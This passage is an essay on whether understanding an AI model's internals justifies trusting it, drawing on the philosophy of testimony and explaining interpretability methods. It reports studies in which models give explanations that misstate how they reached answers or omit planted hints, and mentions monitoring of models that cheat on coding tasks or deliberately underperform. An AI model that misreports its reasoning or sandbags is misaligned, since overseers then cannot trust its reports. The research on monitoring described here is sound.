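# Understanding a model's internals as a reason to trust its judgments

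## Similarity, track record and understanding as grounds for trust

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside an AI model between the question and the answer. One hope is that it will help people decide whether to believe answers that nobody can check, since knowing how a model arrived at an answer might be a reason to accept it. Whether it is a reason, and how strong a reason, is partly a technical question and partly one for epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge and rational belief.

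Suppose a diagnostic AI system classifies a small spot on a patient's left lung as cancer, but the doctor looks at the same scan and sees an old scar. A biopsy would settle the matter but would be dangerous for this frail patient, so the doctor has to decide what to believe without one. The philosopher Benjamin Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers a doctor in roughly this position who defers to a system's diagnosis without knowing what weighed most heavily in it.

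A ground for trust is a reason that makes it rational to believe something because another person or system judges it true. The doctor has three candidate grounds for trusting the system. It might resemble her in the ways that matter, as a second doctor would (similarity). It might have been right before (track record). Or someone might have looked inside it and seen how it got from the scan to the verdict (understanding).

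### Trusting a judgment and relying on a device

People rely on many things that they would not ordinarily say they trust. Elizabeth Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, defines reliance in a way that covers both people and things. On her definition, someone relies on a fact if they accept it and act in a way that will probably turn out well only if the fact holds. A driver who passes the last petrol station relies on there being enough petrol in the tank. A gardener who goes on holiday without making other arrangements relies on a neighbor to water the plants.

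The gardener can rely on her neighbor to water the plants just because he has always done it. She can also rely on his promise. If he knows that she is counting on the promise and waters the plants for that reason, she trusts him in a sense that doesn't apply to a petrol tank. Fricker illustrates the difference between reliance and trust with the example of a gossip. Someone who wants news to spread may tell it "in confidence" to a person who never keeps a secret, and so rely on that person to be untrustworthy.

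In this richer sense, people can trust an AI model only if it can take on a commitment and act because of it. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on how the philosophy of testimony should deal with AI, notes that philosophers often think trust holds only between persons, and that most accounts of testimony require an intention to communicate. Bell presumes that current systems lack such mental states, but grants that some philosophers disagree. Bell proposes treating an AI system as if it were a human witness wherever that helps to answer a question, and using words like "testimony" only in this as-if sense.

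The doctor's problem concerns what Fricker calls epistemic trust, which doesn't require a promise. It means taking the fact that someone believes something as a reason to believe it oneself, unless there is reason not to. This goes beyond relying on a device. A thermometer's reading depends on a single quantity, temperature, and any textbook explains why. A verdict of cancer results from weighing evidence, so the doctor can ask whether the evidence was relevant and the weighing sound. The distinction isn't sharp. Linda Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities of a kind, as Anne Baril notes in a review of Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority*. Here, a system "judges" something true if it gives that as its answer based on its input, whether or not it also has beliefs.

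### The argument from similarity

The case for similarity as a ground for trust begins with trust in oneself. Richard Foley (2001), in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others*, and Linda Zagzebski (2013), in *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth*, both defend a version of it. Leaving aside some differences between their versions, the argument is as follows.

1. Nobody can show that their own faculties (perception, memory, reasoning) are reliable as a whole without using those same faculties.
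2. Everyone trusts their faculties anyway, and has to in order to lead a normal life.
3. By using their faculties, people discover that other people have faculties of the same kind.
4. Consistency requires treating like cases alike, and the mere fact that some faculties are one's own does not make them more reliable.
5. So anyone who trusts their own faculties should give other people's beliefs some initial credit, which further evidence may take away.

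People can still catch their mistakes by checking memory against perception, perception against a second look, and both against what others tell them. Every check assumes that some faculty works, so these tests are circular, but Zagzebski thinks they are worth having because many beliefs fail them. Foley's best-known example of this circularity is Descartes, who argued that a good God would not let his clearest perceptions mislead him, but had to rely on those perceptions to argue that God exists. Foley thinks that recent attempts to rule out widespread error with a theory of truth or belief are circular in the same way.

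Self-trust takes the place of a non-circular proof that our faculties are reliable. Zagzebski defines it as relying on our faculties and having the confidence in them that we would have if such a proof were available.

Foley and Zagzebski disagree about why self-trust should extend to other people. Foley appeals both to shared faculties and to the shared origins of beliefs. Each person took most of their beliefs from parents, teachers and neighbors, so if the beliefs are sound, the sources must be too. Zagzebski doubts the argument from origins. Even if someone is reliable and got 90 percent of their beliefs from a certain group, the group or any given member of it may still be unreliable, because its members may have passed on the truer part of what they believed. Zagzebski therefore bases the argument on faculties. Self-trust, in this account, commits a person to trusting others who are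 in similar circumstances, have similar powers, and are equally conscientious. Zagzebski (2017), *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, defines being conscientious as using one's faculties as well as one can to get the truth. Zagzebski argues that a person who admits that others meet these conditions but still consults only their own faculties must care more about those faculties than about the truth.

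The conclusion is only that another person's belief always counts as some evidence, which other evidence may easily outweigh. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, compares this attitude to presuming a defendant innocent until proven guilty. Additional believers add weight only if they reached the belief independently. A million people who all took a belief from one source may count for no more than that source.

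### Fricker's objection

Fricker accepts that nobody can avoid trusting themselves, but denies that this implies anything about trusting other people. She holds that trust in others rests on evidence about them.

Part of Fricker's objection concerns which similarities count. She accepts that if certain features of a person explain why that person is reliable, others with those features are probably reliable too. But this principle has to be applied feature by feature, after finding out which features explain the reliability. Being human explains why people are right about dull matters, such as whether there is a table in the room, but not why anyone is right about what happened at an important meeting or which laptop is the best value. Reliability on those questions depends on training, experience and care, which vary from person to person. And very often, trust does not depend on a comparison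 with oneself at all. A patient who has no skill in diagnosis and did not go to medical school can still trust a doctor who went to an excellent one.

The other part of the objection concerns the appeal to consistency. Fricker thinks people rely on their own faculties because they have no alternative, and that this reason does not carry over to the faculties of others, however similar. Suppose someone fleeing a predator can escape only over a rotten-looking bridge. It makes sense to run across, but a survivor can consistently refuse to cross the next rotten-looking bridge if there is a choice. Fricker compares self-trust to the first crossing. Baril makes much the same point with another example. If you trust yourself only because someone will give you a cupcake for doing so, you do not yet have a reason to trust Joe, whose faculties are just like yours.

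The best reply, which draws on Zagzebski, is that Fricker's standard is arbitrary because it demands evidence of other people's reliability when nobody's trust in themselves is based on such evidence. A person has to trust their own faculties before they can collect or weigh any evidence. Zagzebski makes the stronger claim that self-trust is more basic than reasons, since something is a reason only because a conscientious person, on reflection, takes it as a sign of the truth. On that view, the medical-school diploma counts as evidence about the doctor only because the patient already trusts the faculties that interpret it.

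This reply shows that trust cannot ultimately rest on evidence. It seems less successful at showing that others are owed trust without evidence, because Fricker's asymmetry remains. People can and do suspend trust in particular other people, but they cannot suspend trust in all their own faculties and carry on. The reply also requires self-trust to be rational and not just unavoidable. Benton (2014), in *Believing on Authority*, doubts that it is, because continuing to believe something after discovering that one has no independent grounds for it is not usually rational. Fricker herself suggests what she regards as the strongest remaining option for the other side, which is that once people know that others are built to be capable of knowledge, perhaps respect requires presuming them reliable until shown otherwise. She rejects it because respect for a person is not a reason to think that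 their beliefs are true. The two sides reach similar conclusions about everyday matters. On specialist matters, such as reading a scan, Fricker's account looks closer to how people properly decide whom to believe.

### Whether an AI model shares our faculties

For the doctor and her diagnostic system, the dispute matters less than a condition both sides share. Whether the case for extending trust rests on consistency or on evidence, similarity supports it only if the other party really has the relevant faculties. This is hardly in question with people, but it is with an AI model.

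The diagnostic system takes in only the pixels of an image. Its skill comes from adjusting numbers to fit a collection of labeled scans, not from examining patients or learning anatomy from a textbook. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, seems more like a human expert because it discusses its answers much as a colleague would, but sounding human is weak evidence about its faculties. Bell observes that its output has the look and feel of human testimony. Engineers train language models to predict text that people wrote, so a model would sound human whether or not it reasoned as humans do.

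It is also doubtful that AI systems are conscientious. Bell mentions sycophancy, the tendency of language models to give users the answers they seem to want, which in a person would be a failure to aim at the truth. Lange adds that AI systems lack the signs, such as hesitation and self-doubt, by which people notice that an expert is beyond their competence. This is truer of an image classifier than of a chatbot, which readily expresses doubt and gives reasons, though these may not reflect how it reached its answer.

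Drawing on a reliable source does not make a language model reliable, particularly on questions the source never addressed, and those are often the questions people most want a model to answer. This limits Foley's appeal to common origins, which might seem to suit models better than the appeal to common faculties because they got most of their material from human writing. Zagzebski's point about numbers also applies, since a thousand copies of one model that agree are closer to one witness than to a thousand.

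None of this proves that AI models lack the relevant faculties. Training may well have led some of them to work through certain problems as a careful person would. But people can't learn this about a model from ordinary acquaintance, as they do with one another, so someone would have to investigate.

### Track record

Trust does not require similarity, since patients trust doctors whose skills they don't share. A source has a track record when most of its past judgments that people could check were right. This applies equally to a person, a model or a thermometer.

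Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital had tested the system on 1,000 old scans for which a later biopsy gave the answer, and that the system was right on 940 and the doctor on 900. Lange sets out the argument that the better record should then decide whose verdict to adopt. On this argument, if a source reliably does better than you, you will be right most often by adopting its verdict outright, and mixing in your own weaker judgment can only make you right less often. Zagzebski likewise holds that an authority's belief should replace your own reasons.

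Suppose the system is right on 94 percent of scans, the doctor is right on 90 percent, and they make their mistakes independently. Then the system will be right and the doctor wrong in 9.4 percent of cases (0.94 × 0.10), and the doctor will be right and the system wrong in 5.4 percent (0.06 × 0.90). So when they disagree, the system is right about 64 percent of the time. The doctor does better to side with it, but she should be much less confident than its 94 percent record suggests.

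Lange rejects outright replacement and prefers to treat the system's verdict as one weighty reason among others. He thinks people should hold back if the question lies outside the area in which the system was tested, if there are signs of systematic error, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if they have evidence that the system plausibly did not take into account. For example, the doctor might know that her patient had tuberculosis in youth, which can leave scars on the lung, but the scan does not include that history.

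The worry about untested areas is the most serious, because a track record covers only cases that people could check. *Trust & Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research* cites the engineering definition of reliability, which is the probability that an item will perform its function under given conditions for a stated time. If the conditions change, the old figure no longer applies. Even in Fricker's gardener example, a count of past waterings is not enough. Fricker writes that the neighbor's habits and underlying psychology must give some ground for expecting the pattern to continue.

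Two systems could each be right on the same 940 scans for different reasons. One might respond to the outline of the spot, and the other to traces of the scanner, which correlate with disease at this hospital because it happened to send its sickest patients to one machine. The second system uses a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on familiar cases for reasons that fail on others. The two may well disagree on a patient from another hospital, and the doctor can't tell from their records which one she has.

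### Understanding, and what there is to look at

One could tell the two systems apart by understanding what each responds to. Zagzebski describes understanding as a grasp of how parts relate to one another and to the whole, as when someone learns the layout of a city from a map. In an AI model, the parts are parts of a calculation.

Almost all current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network turns its input, such as the pixels of a scan or the words of a question, into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule such as replacing anything negative with zero, and passes the outcome to the next layer. Real networks include other operations too, but this is the basic pattern. Programmers set up a training procedure that adjusts the weights in small steps,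 over a great many examples, until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Because programmers don't choose the weights themselves, nobody has written down the rules by which the finished network works. Anyone with access to the network can print out every number in it, but it is hard to say what the numbers mean.

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. In a large language model the list is thousands of numbers long, and a single number seldom means much on its own, so researchers look for patterns across the list. A feature is a pattern that stands for something a person can name. The diagnostic system might have a feature for "ragged edge" that is strongly present when the spot has an irregular outline. A language model doing arithmetic might have one for "ends in 91".

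A circuit is a set of connected features, or other network components, that together carry out one step or task. If "ragged edge" and "denser than the surrounding tissue" both feed into "tumor", and "tumor" raises the score for cancer, those features and their connections form a circuit. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find which features and circuits cause a model's outputs.

A feature can be present in a network without causing its output. A network might represent the ragged edge of a spot but still base its verdict on the scanner. Researchers test for causation with interventions, in which they deliberately change an activation and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. If the ragged edge drives the verdict, removing that feature from the activation, while leaving the scan and the rest of the activation unchanged, should lower the score for cancer.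 If the score doesn't change, either the explanation is wrong or another part of the network compensates. Steering is an intervention that strengthens or weakens a feature to push the model's behavior in a chosen direction.

Suppose researchers have done all this for the doctor's system and find that the outline of the spot produced the verdict. The doctor now has information that 940 correct answers could not give her, but it is less clear that she has a new kind of reason to trust the verdict. She takes a ragged outline as a sign of cancer because of her own training and because doctors have found it to be one in the past, so the support she gets from understanding the system may depend on self-trust and track record. She also has to believe the researchers' explanation, which could be false or cover only part of what the network did. Is seeing how a model reached an answer a separate ground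 for believing it, or does it only help people apply the other two?

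## What knowing a colleague's reasons adds

People can't see inside one another's heads, so the most familiar way to learn how someone reached a judgment is to ask for their reasons. Suppose the doctor shows the scan to a radiologist who, like the AI system, reads the spot as cancer. If he said nothing more, she would have only his training and record to judge by. But he explains that the outline is ragged, with fine lines running into the surrounding tissue, that the spot lacks the calcium often found in old scars, and that it has grown from 8 to 11 millimeters since a scan two years ago.

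She can check these claims one at a time. She can look at the outline herself and measure the spot on the old scan again. She might find that the two scanners imaged the lung in slices of different thickness, so a 3-millimeter difference could be measurement error. The argument from growth would then fail, although the radiologist's general record would be as good as before. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a paper on how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, calls this kind of support direct argumentative justification. The hearer gains good grounds for the conclusion by gaining good grounds for the premises and for thinking that they support it.

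She can also learn from the reasons whether he based his verdict on the right facts. If the radiologist had said that the referral letter mentioned suspected cancer, or that he had already seen four tumors that morning, she would learn little about this spot from his verdict. Goldman gives a simpler example. You sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone describes the make and color of each passing car, and it seems reasonable to believe the descriptions. Then you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Philosophers call such a discovery a defeater, meaning information that removes a reason for belief, though this one doesn't show that any of the descriptions was false.

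Finally, knowing the reasons for a judgment helps us see where it is likely to go wrong. A radiologist who relies heavily on ragged outlines will tend to misread scars that have ragged outlines, and this patient's tuberculosis may have left one. The doctor knows about the tuberculosis, but the radiologist didn't mention it and may not know. She could not have learned from his overall success rate that he might be wrong about this patient.

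### When two colleagues agree

Suppose a second radiologist also says cancer. How much this adds depends on how the second radiologist got there, and Goldman works out the dependence with probabilities. Write H for the hypothesis that the spot is cancer, and X and Y for the events that the first and second radiologists say it is. The first verdict supports H to the extent that this ratio exceeds 1:

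P(X | H) / P(X | not-H)

The two verdicts together support H to the extent that this one does:

[P(X | H) × P(Y | X and H)] / [P(X | not-H) × P(Y | X and not-H)]

The second verdict therefore adds support only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. If Y is equally likely to agree in both cases, the two terms for Y cancel and the second ratio equals the first. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

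Suppose that cancer and scar are equally likely at the start, and that the first radiologist says "cancer" for 90 percent of cancers and 10 percent of scars. A verdict of "cancer" from this radiologist alone raises the probability of cancer from 50 to 90 percent.

| How the second radiologist reaches the verdict | Chance of agreeing if the first is right | Chance of agreeing if the first is wrong | Probability of cancer after both verdicts |
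|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the scan separately, with the same skill | 90% | 10% | 98.8% |
| Hears the first radiologist's reasons and looks for flaws | 95% | 50% | 94.5% |
| Usually goes along with the first, whatever the truth | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Always copies the first | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The doctor can't tell from the radiologists' verdicts which row applies, but their reasons help. If both cite the same measurement by the same technician, an error in that measurement would mislead both. If one cites the outline and the other a separate test, their agreement is stronger evidence.

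Goldman reports that the philosopher John Pollock proposed assuming that opinions are independent until something suggests otherwise. Goldman rejects this default because people who work in one field so often share influences, even when they haven't influenced one another. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that opinions which depend on one another can still add weight, and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. The algebra is sound when a follower is equally likely to agree whether the leader is right or wrong, so how widely the argument applies depends on how often that is true. A follower who chose a leader carefully has provided some evidence about that leader, and so is not a pure reflector.

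### Believing someone whose reasons one can't assess

The doctor can make good use of all this because she knows some radiology, but the patient's daughter does not. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, describes the daughter's position as one in which a person, B, has good reasons to believe that another person, A, has good reasons to believe something. B may not have carried out the inquiry or be capable of doing so, and may be unable to judge its merits or even understand how the evidence supports the conclusion. Hardwig admits that he could not master freshman calculus and doubts that any amount of effort would enable him to understand the evidence for relativity. He still thinks that B's belief is rational, because otherwise most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational.

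Experts are often in the daughter's position too. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Some people spent perhaps 50 person-years building equipment, then about 50 physicists spent about as long collecting the data, and five groups in different places analyzed it. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig adds that B's reasons are evidence only that A knows what A is talking about, not evidence for the conclusion. One argument for this is that the case for the conclusion gets no stronger when B finds out that A has evidence. That is true for anyone who already has A's evidence, but it doesn't seem true for the daughter, who had none. A competent radiologist's verdict gives her reason to think cancer more likely, and evidence doesn't seem to need to do more than that.

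If Hardwig is right that people can rationally believe an expert without understanding the expert's reasons, it is unclear what hearing those reasons adds. If the doctor can assess all of the radiologist's reasons, she can reach the conclusion herself and doesn't need to trust him. If the daughter can assess none of them, she still has to rely on his training and record, as she did before he explained anything. So reasons seem either to make trust unnecessary or to add nothing to it. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* similarly distinguishes assessing the issue oneself from assessing the people who testify about it, and calls the former extremely unpromising for novices because they lack the experts' training.

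Most people, however, can assess some of the reasons. Goldman distinguishes esoteric statements, whose truth a given novice can't determine, from exoteric ones, whose truth the novice can. The daughter can't tell whether a lack of calcium points to cancer, but she can see on the two images that the spot is bigger. She may also know more about her mother's tuberculosis than anyone at the hospital. An esoteric statement can also become exoteric over time. Only astronomers can now work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but on the day itself anyone in the street there could tell. Similarly, if the radiologist's reasons imply that the spot will keep growing, the daughter can test them by looking at the next scan.

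People who could check everything often lack the time. Suppose the radiologist's full account has ten steps, and the doctor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that two of them are wrong. She checks three at random. If two steps are wrong, she has a 53 percent chance of finding at least one. If all three hold up, the probability that the account contains the two errors falls from 50 to about 32 percent. She now has more reason to believe the seven steps she didn't check, but she is still trusting him about them.

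It also takes less skill to recognize a bad reason than to weigh good ones. The daughter can see without knowing any radiology that a sentence in a referral letter is not a feature of the scan. Laypeople can also take conflicts of interest into account without understanding the research itself. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Hardwig agrees that suspicions of bias or bad faith can justify a layperson in refusing to defer, and notes that they matter more to laypeople than to colleagues, who can test the arguments directly.

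Someone who can't follow any of an argument's content may still learn from how the argument goes. Goldman thinks that if one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, a novice can infer that the first probably knows more. He calls this indirect argumentative justification, because it supports the conclusion through the speaker's expertise. He is cautious about it, since a polished speaker can seem better informed than a halting one who knows more. This should worry anyone who hopes to judge a language model this way, because such models write fluently about almost everything.

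Even though the doctor can check everything the radiologist said, she still has to trust him not to have left out anything important. She can assess only the reasons he gave. If he noticed something typical of a scar and didn't mention it, every statement in his account could be true and his verdict could still be poor.

### Whether the verdict should replace one's own reasons

Zagzebski's preemption thesis, modeled on Joseph Raz's account of political authority, holds that an authority's belief should replace one's own reasons. An expert has authority for someone who judges, after careful thought, that believing what the expert believes is more likely to lead to the truth than working the matter out alone. If the doctor judges this about the radiologist, she should set aside her own impression that the spot is a scar and adopt his verdict, so his explanation might seem pointless.

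Arnon Keren objects that someone deciding whether to sell shares has only two options, whereas the doctor deciding what to believe can also suspend judgment. She may do better to suspend it in some cases where she and the radiologist disagree. Zagzebski replies that the radiologist can suspend judgment too, and that the doctor will still do best by following him, including when he suspends judgment, although someone who fears error more than they value truth might reasonably suspend judgment more often.

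The thesis does guard against the mistake of counting the same evidence twice. The radiologist has already taken the ragged outline into account. If the doctor becomes more confident when she hears his verdict, and again when she hears about the outline, she has counted the outline twice. Lange's alternative, which treats an expert's verdict as one weighty reason among others, needs some way of preventing this.

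But before the doctor can let his verdict replace her reasons, she has to judge that he is more likely than she is to be right about this spot. His reasons bear on that judgment because they suggest he didn't know about the tuberculosis. On the most sensible reading, preemption covers the considerations an authority has already weighed, and it leaves open whether the authority weighed everything that matters.

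On Hardwig's view, a layperson may raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can say how good they are. So the doctor can go back to the radiologist and tell him about the tuberculosis instead of adjusting the verdict herself. He might change his mind, or he might answer the objection by saying that he would expect a tuberculosis scar of that age to contain calcium.

### People as witnesses to their own reasons

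So far we have assumed that the radiologist accurately reported why he said cancer. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gave reasons to doubt such reports. In one experiment they described, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and picked the best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it could have played a part, nearly all of them denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe the causes of their judgments but infer them from common ideas about what would make someone judge that way. These inferences are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

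A radiologist is in a better position to explain his judgment than the shoppers, whose stockings didn't really differ. He has been trained in what to look for, and he sometimes learns how his cases turned out. But he could still have decided within a second that the spot looked like cancer, because of something he couldn't name, and then listed the features textbooks associate with cancer.

An account of someone's reasons is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the judgment. If the radiologist's account weren't faithful, the doctor could still check his argument, because its premises are about the scan. If the outline is ragged and ragged outlines indicate cancer, she has a reason to believe that the spot is cancer. But she couldn't use the account to tell whether his judgment responded to relevant facts, where it would fail, or whether a second radiologist had reached the verdict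 independently.

### What language models write about their reasoning

An AI model can give explanations very similar to the shoppers'. In 2025 researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from the company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They used an attribution graph, a diagram of how features inside a model influence one another and the output. The model used two paths at once. One estimated the rough size of the sum, at about 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, using a memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

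According to the researchers, the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned the explanation from people's descriptions of how they add, while training shaped its addition circuits without any such description. The model's explanation is a good, easily checked argument that the answer is 95, but it is a false report of what the model did. Anyone who believed it would expect the model to add much longer numbers by the same procedure, and nothing in the two paths supports that expectation.

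The model gave that explanation after answering. Newer models usually write out their reasoning first, in what researchers call a chain of thought, which ought to be more informative. A language model computes each new word from the words so far, including its own, so written reasoning can affect the answer only if it comes before the answer.

The standard way to test a chain of thought is to plant a hint. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a clue that points to a particular option, such as a remark from the user favoring it. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.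 Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so length is not evidence that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. How a model was trained predicted the rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. Across all 12 models, the reasoning acknowledged a user's suggestion in 53.9 percent of the cases where the suggestion had changed the answer. These rates depend on a judgment about what counts as an acknowledgment. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart.

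The differences between models matter to anyone who reads a chain of thought and finds nothing wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an improper influence changes 20 percent of a model's answers, and that the reasoning never mentions such an influence when there was none. If the reasoning mentions it in 90 percent of the answers it changed, then finding no mention lowers the probability of improper influence from 20 percent to about 2 percent. If the reasoning mentions it in only 40 percent of them, the probability falls only to 13 percent. Users don't know how often the influences that worry them change answers or how often the reasoning mentions them, since planted hints on exam questions may not resemble those influences.

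Many users don't see the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced a model. The hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 percent of cases, in both the reasoning and the visible answer in 32.4 percent, in neither in 11.8 percent, and only in the answer in 0.5 percent. The study searched for keywords, so some of these mentions may not acknowledge that the hint had an effect. Still, someone who reads only the final answer, including any justification in it, misses most of the evidence.

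Written reasoning can be useful without being faithful. Researchers call reasoning monitorable if a person or another model reading it can detect what they need to know about the model's behavior. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) separates several tests of this. One is whether a monitor can find evidence that a change to the input influenced the model. Another is whether it can find a valid route to a correct answer, and a third is whether it can detect misconduct, such as cheating on a coding task that has no honest solution. A model could do well on one test and badly on another. Monitors have caught cheating on coding tasks with high reliability, according to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), but results on detecting models that deliberately underperform are mixed.

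That paper also tests a hopeful explanation of the failures with hints. Models could answer most of the hinted questions without writing anything down, so their reasoning may have just rationalized answers they had already computed. If so, reasoning should reveal more on problems that a model can't solve without it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports some support for this from *MonitorBench*, a collection of such tests, which found influences harder to detect when they mainly affected the final response than when they also shaped the steps leading to it. But *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* presents cases in which the model needed its written reasoning to reach the answer, and the monitor still failed. So a model can depend on what it writes and still leave out something that affected the result. The radiologist could do the same if he really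 worked through the outline, the calcium and the growth, but didn't mention that he looked so hard for signs of cancer only because of the referral letter.

A reader can check a model's argument whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer, and doing so is worthwhile even when the answer is right. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* tests whether monitors can find errors in models' solutions to difficult physics questions. The three models that wrote the solutions reached the correct final answer 65 percent of the time, and the paper treats a correct answer with an error in the reasoning as the most important case. If a biopsy confirms a model's diagnosis, a doctor who assumes it also confirms the model's reasons might apply a bad reason to her next patient.

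Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, go further and would discourage people from asking models for reasons at all. They argue that step-by-step text makes a model look like a thinker, and that users who also regard it as cleverer than themselves will defer to it. They cite evidence that an apparent explanation can increase trust even if its content is random. Their argument is mostly conceptual, and they call part of its basis anecdotal. The risk seems real for the daughter, who can judge little besides the explanation's style. The doctor would lose something valuable if she stopped asking, because she can check a claim that the spot has grown by 3 millimeters against the old scan, whether or not it played any part in the model's answer.

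### Reasons and causes

When the radiologist says that the spot has grown, he is describing what influenced him and also presenting the growth as a good reason to believe that the spot is cancer. The doctor can ask why 3 millimeters is enough, and he owes her a reply. If the measurement turns out to be wrong, he has to withdraw the reason or find a better one, and his colleagues may think less of him. Zagzebski accepts Benjamin McMyler's point that a relationship between persons adds something important to authority and makes a person's authority stronger than the kind she grants to a GPS.

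*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) describes the aim of research on a model's internals as mechanistic explanation, the kind biologists give when they show how the parts of a cell produce what the cell does. A good mechanistic explanation identifies causes, so people can use it to work out what to change if they want a different result. It doesn't depend on the model's description of itself. Researchers could discover that Claude adds along two paths even though Claude described carrying the 1, just as Nisbett and Wilson could discover that position affected shoppers' choices even though the shoppers denied it.

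What causes a conclusion may not be a good reason for it. If traces of the scanner caused the system's verdict of cancer, they explain the verdict but are no reason to think that this patient has cancer. A good reason for a conclusion may also have played no part in causing it, as the carried 1 shows. An investigator who finds that the ragged outline caused the system's verdict has established a fact about the system, perhaps more securely than the radiologist could establish that the outline caused his own. But the system has not offered the outline as a reason and can't be asked to defend it, so the doctor has to decide for herself whether a ragged outline is a good reason to diagnose cancer in a patient who once had tuberculosis.

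## How researchers read the computation behind an answer

An investigator who has a network's weights can test whether the outline of the spot or the traces of the scanner produced its verdict by running the same input as often as they like and changing any number in the computation. Nisbett and Wilson had no such option, because psychologists can't rerun a shopper's choice with one thing in the shopper's head changed.

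Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide interpreting a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing that hypothesis. They add that researchers have too often treated hypotheses as conclusions, so it matters which steps a given method performs.

Researchers developed most current methods on language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an activation for each token at each layer. An operation called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones.

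### Sparse autoencoders

A network's neurons are hard to interpret one at a time because a single neuron, which outputs one number, often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Under this hypothesis, a network represents each concept as a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons' numbers. These patterns can overlap without much confusion because only a few concepts are present at a time.

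A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train to find these patterns. They feed it a very large number of activations from one layer, which they recorded while the model processed ordinary text. One half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns each activation x into a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero. The other half, the decoder, has one direction for each entry. It multiplies each direction by its entry and adds up the results to get a rebuilt activation, x̂. In a common version, training adjusts both halves to make this quantity as small as possible:

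‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is a penalty for using features, weighted by λ. No entry of f can be negative, and every direction has length 1, so the autoencoder can't avoid the penalty by shrinking the entries and lengthening the directions.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (3, 4), and the decoder has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activation exactly from 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, at a penalty of 7λ. It could also use 5 of the third direction alone, at a penalty of 5λ. Training favors the smaller penalty, so it tends to find patterns that recur as a unit. Because the decoder can have more directions than the activation has numbers, as it does here, a sparse autoencoder can find more concepts than there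 are neurons.

The result is a dictionary of features and, for any new input, a number for how active each feature is. People or other AI models label a feature by reading the passages in which it was most active and looking for what those passages have in common. An early application of this method, published in 2023 in Anthropic's online research series *Transformer Circuits Thread*, used a language model with only one layer.

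A label obtained this way describes a correlation between a pattern and a kind of text, and it may be wrong even if it looks convincing. The dictionary also depends on its training text. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats had one. A feature's absence from the dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

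### Patching and steering

To find out which features produced an output, researchers have to intervene in the model's computation. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run of the model into another. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the standard procedure as three runs, which can be illustrated with two questions about capital cities.

1. In the clean run, the model completes "the capital of France is" with "Paris", and the researchers store its activations.
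2. In the corrupted run, it completes "the capital of Italy is" with "Rome".
3. In the patched run, it processes the question about Italy again, but the researchers overwrite one activation with the stored value from the question about France.

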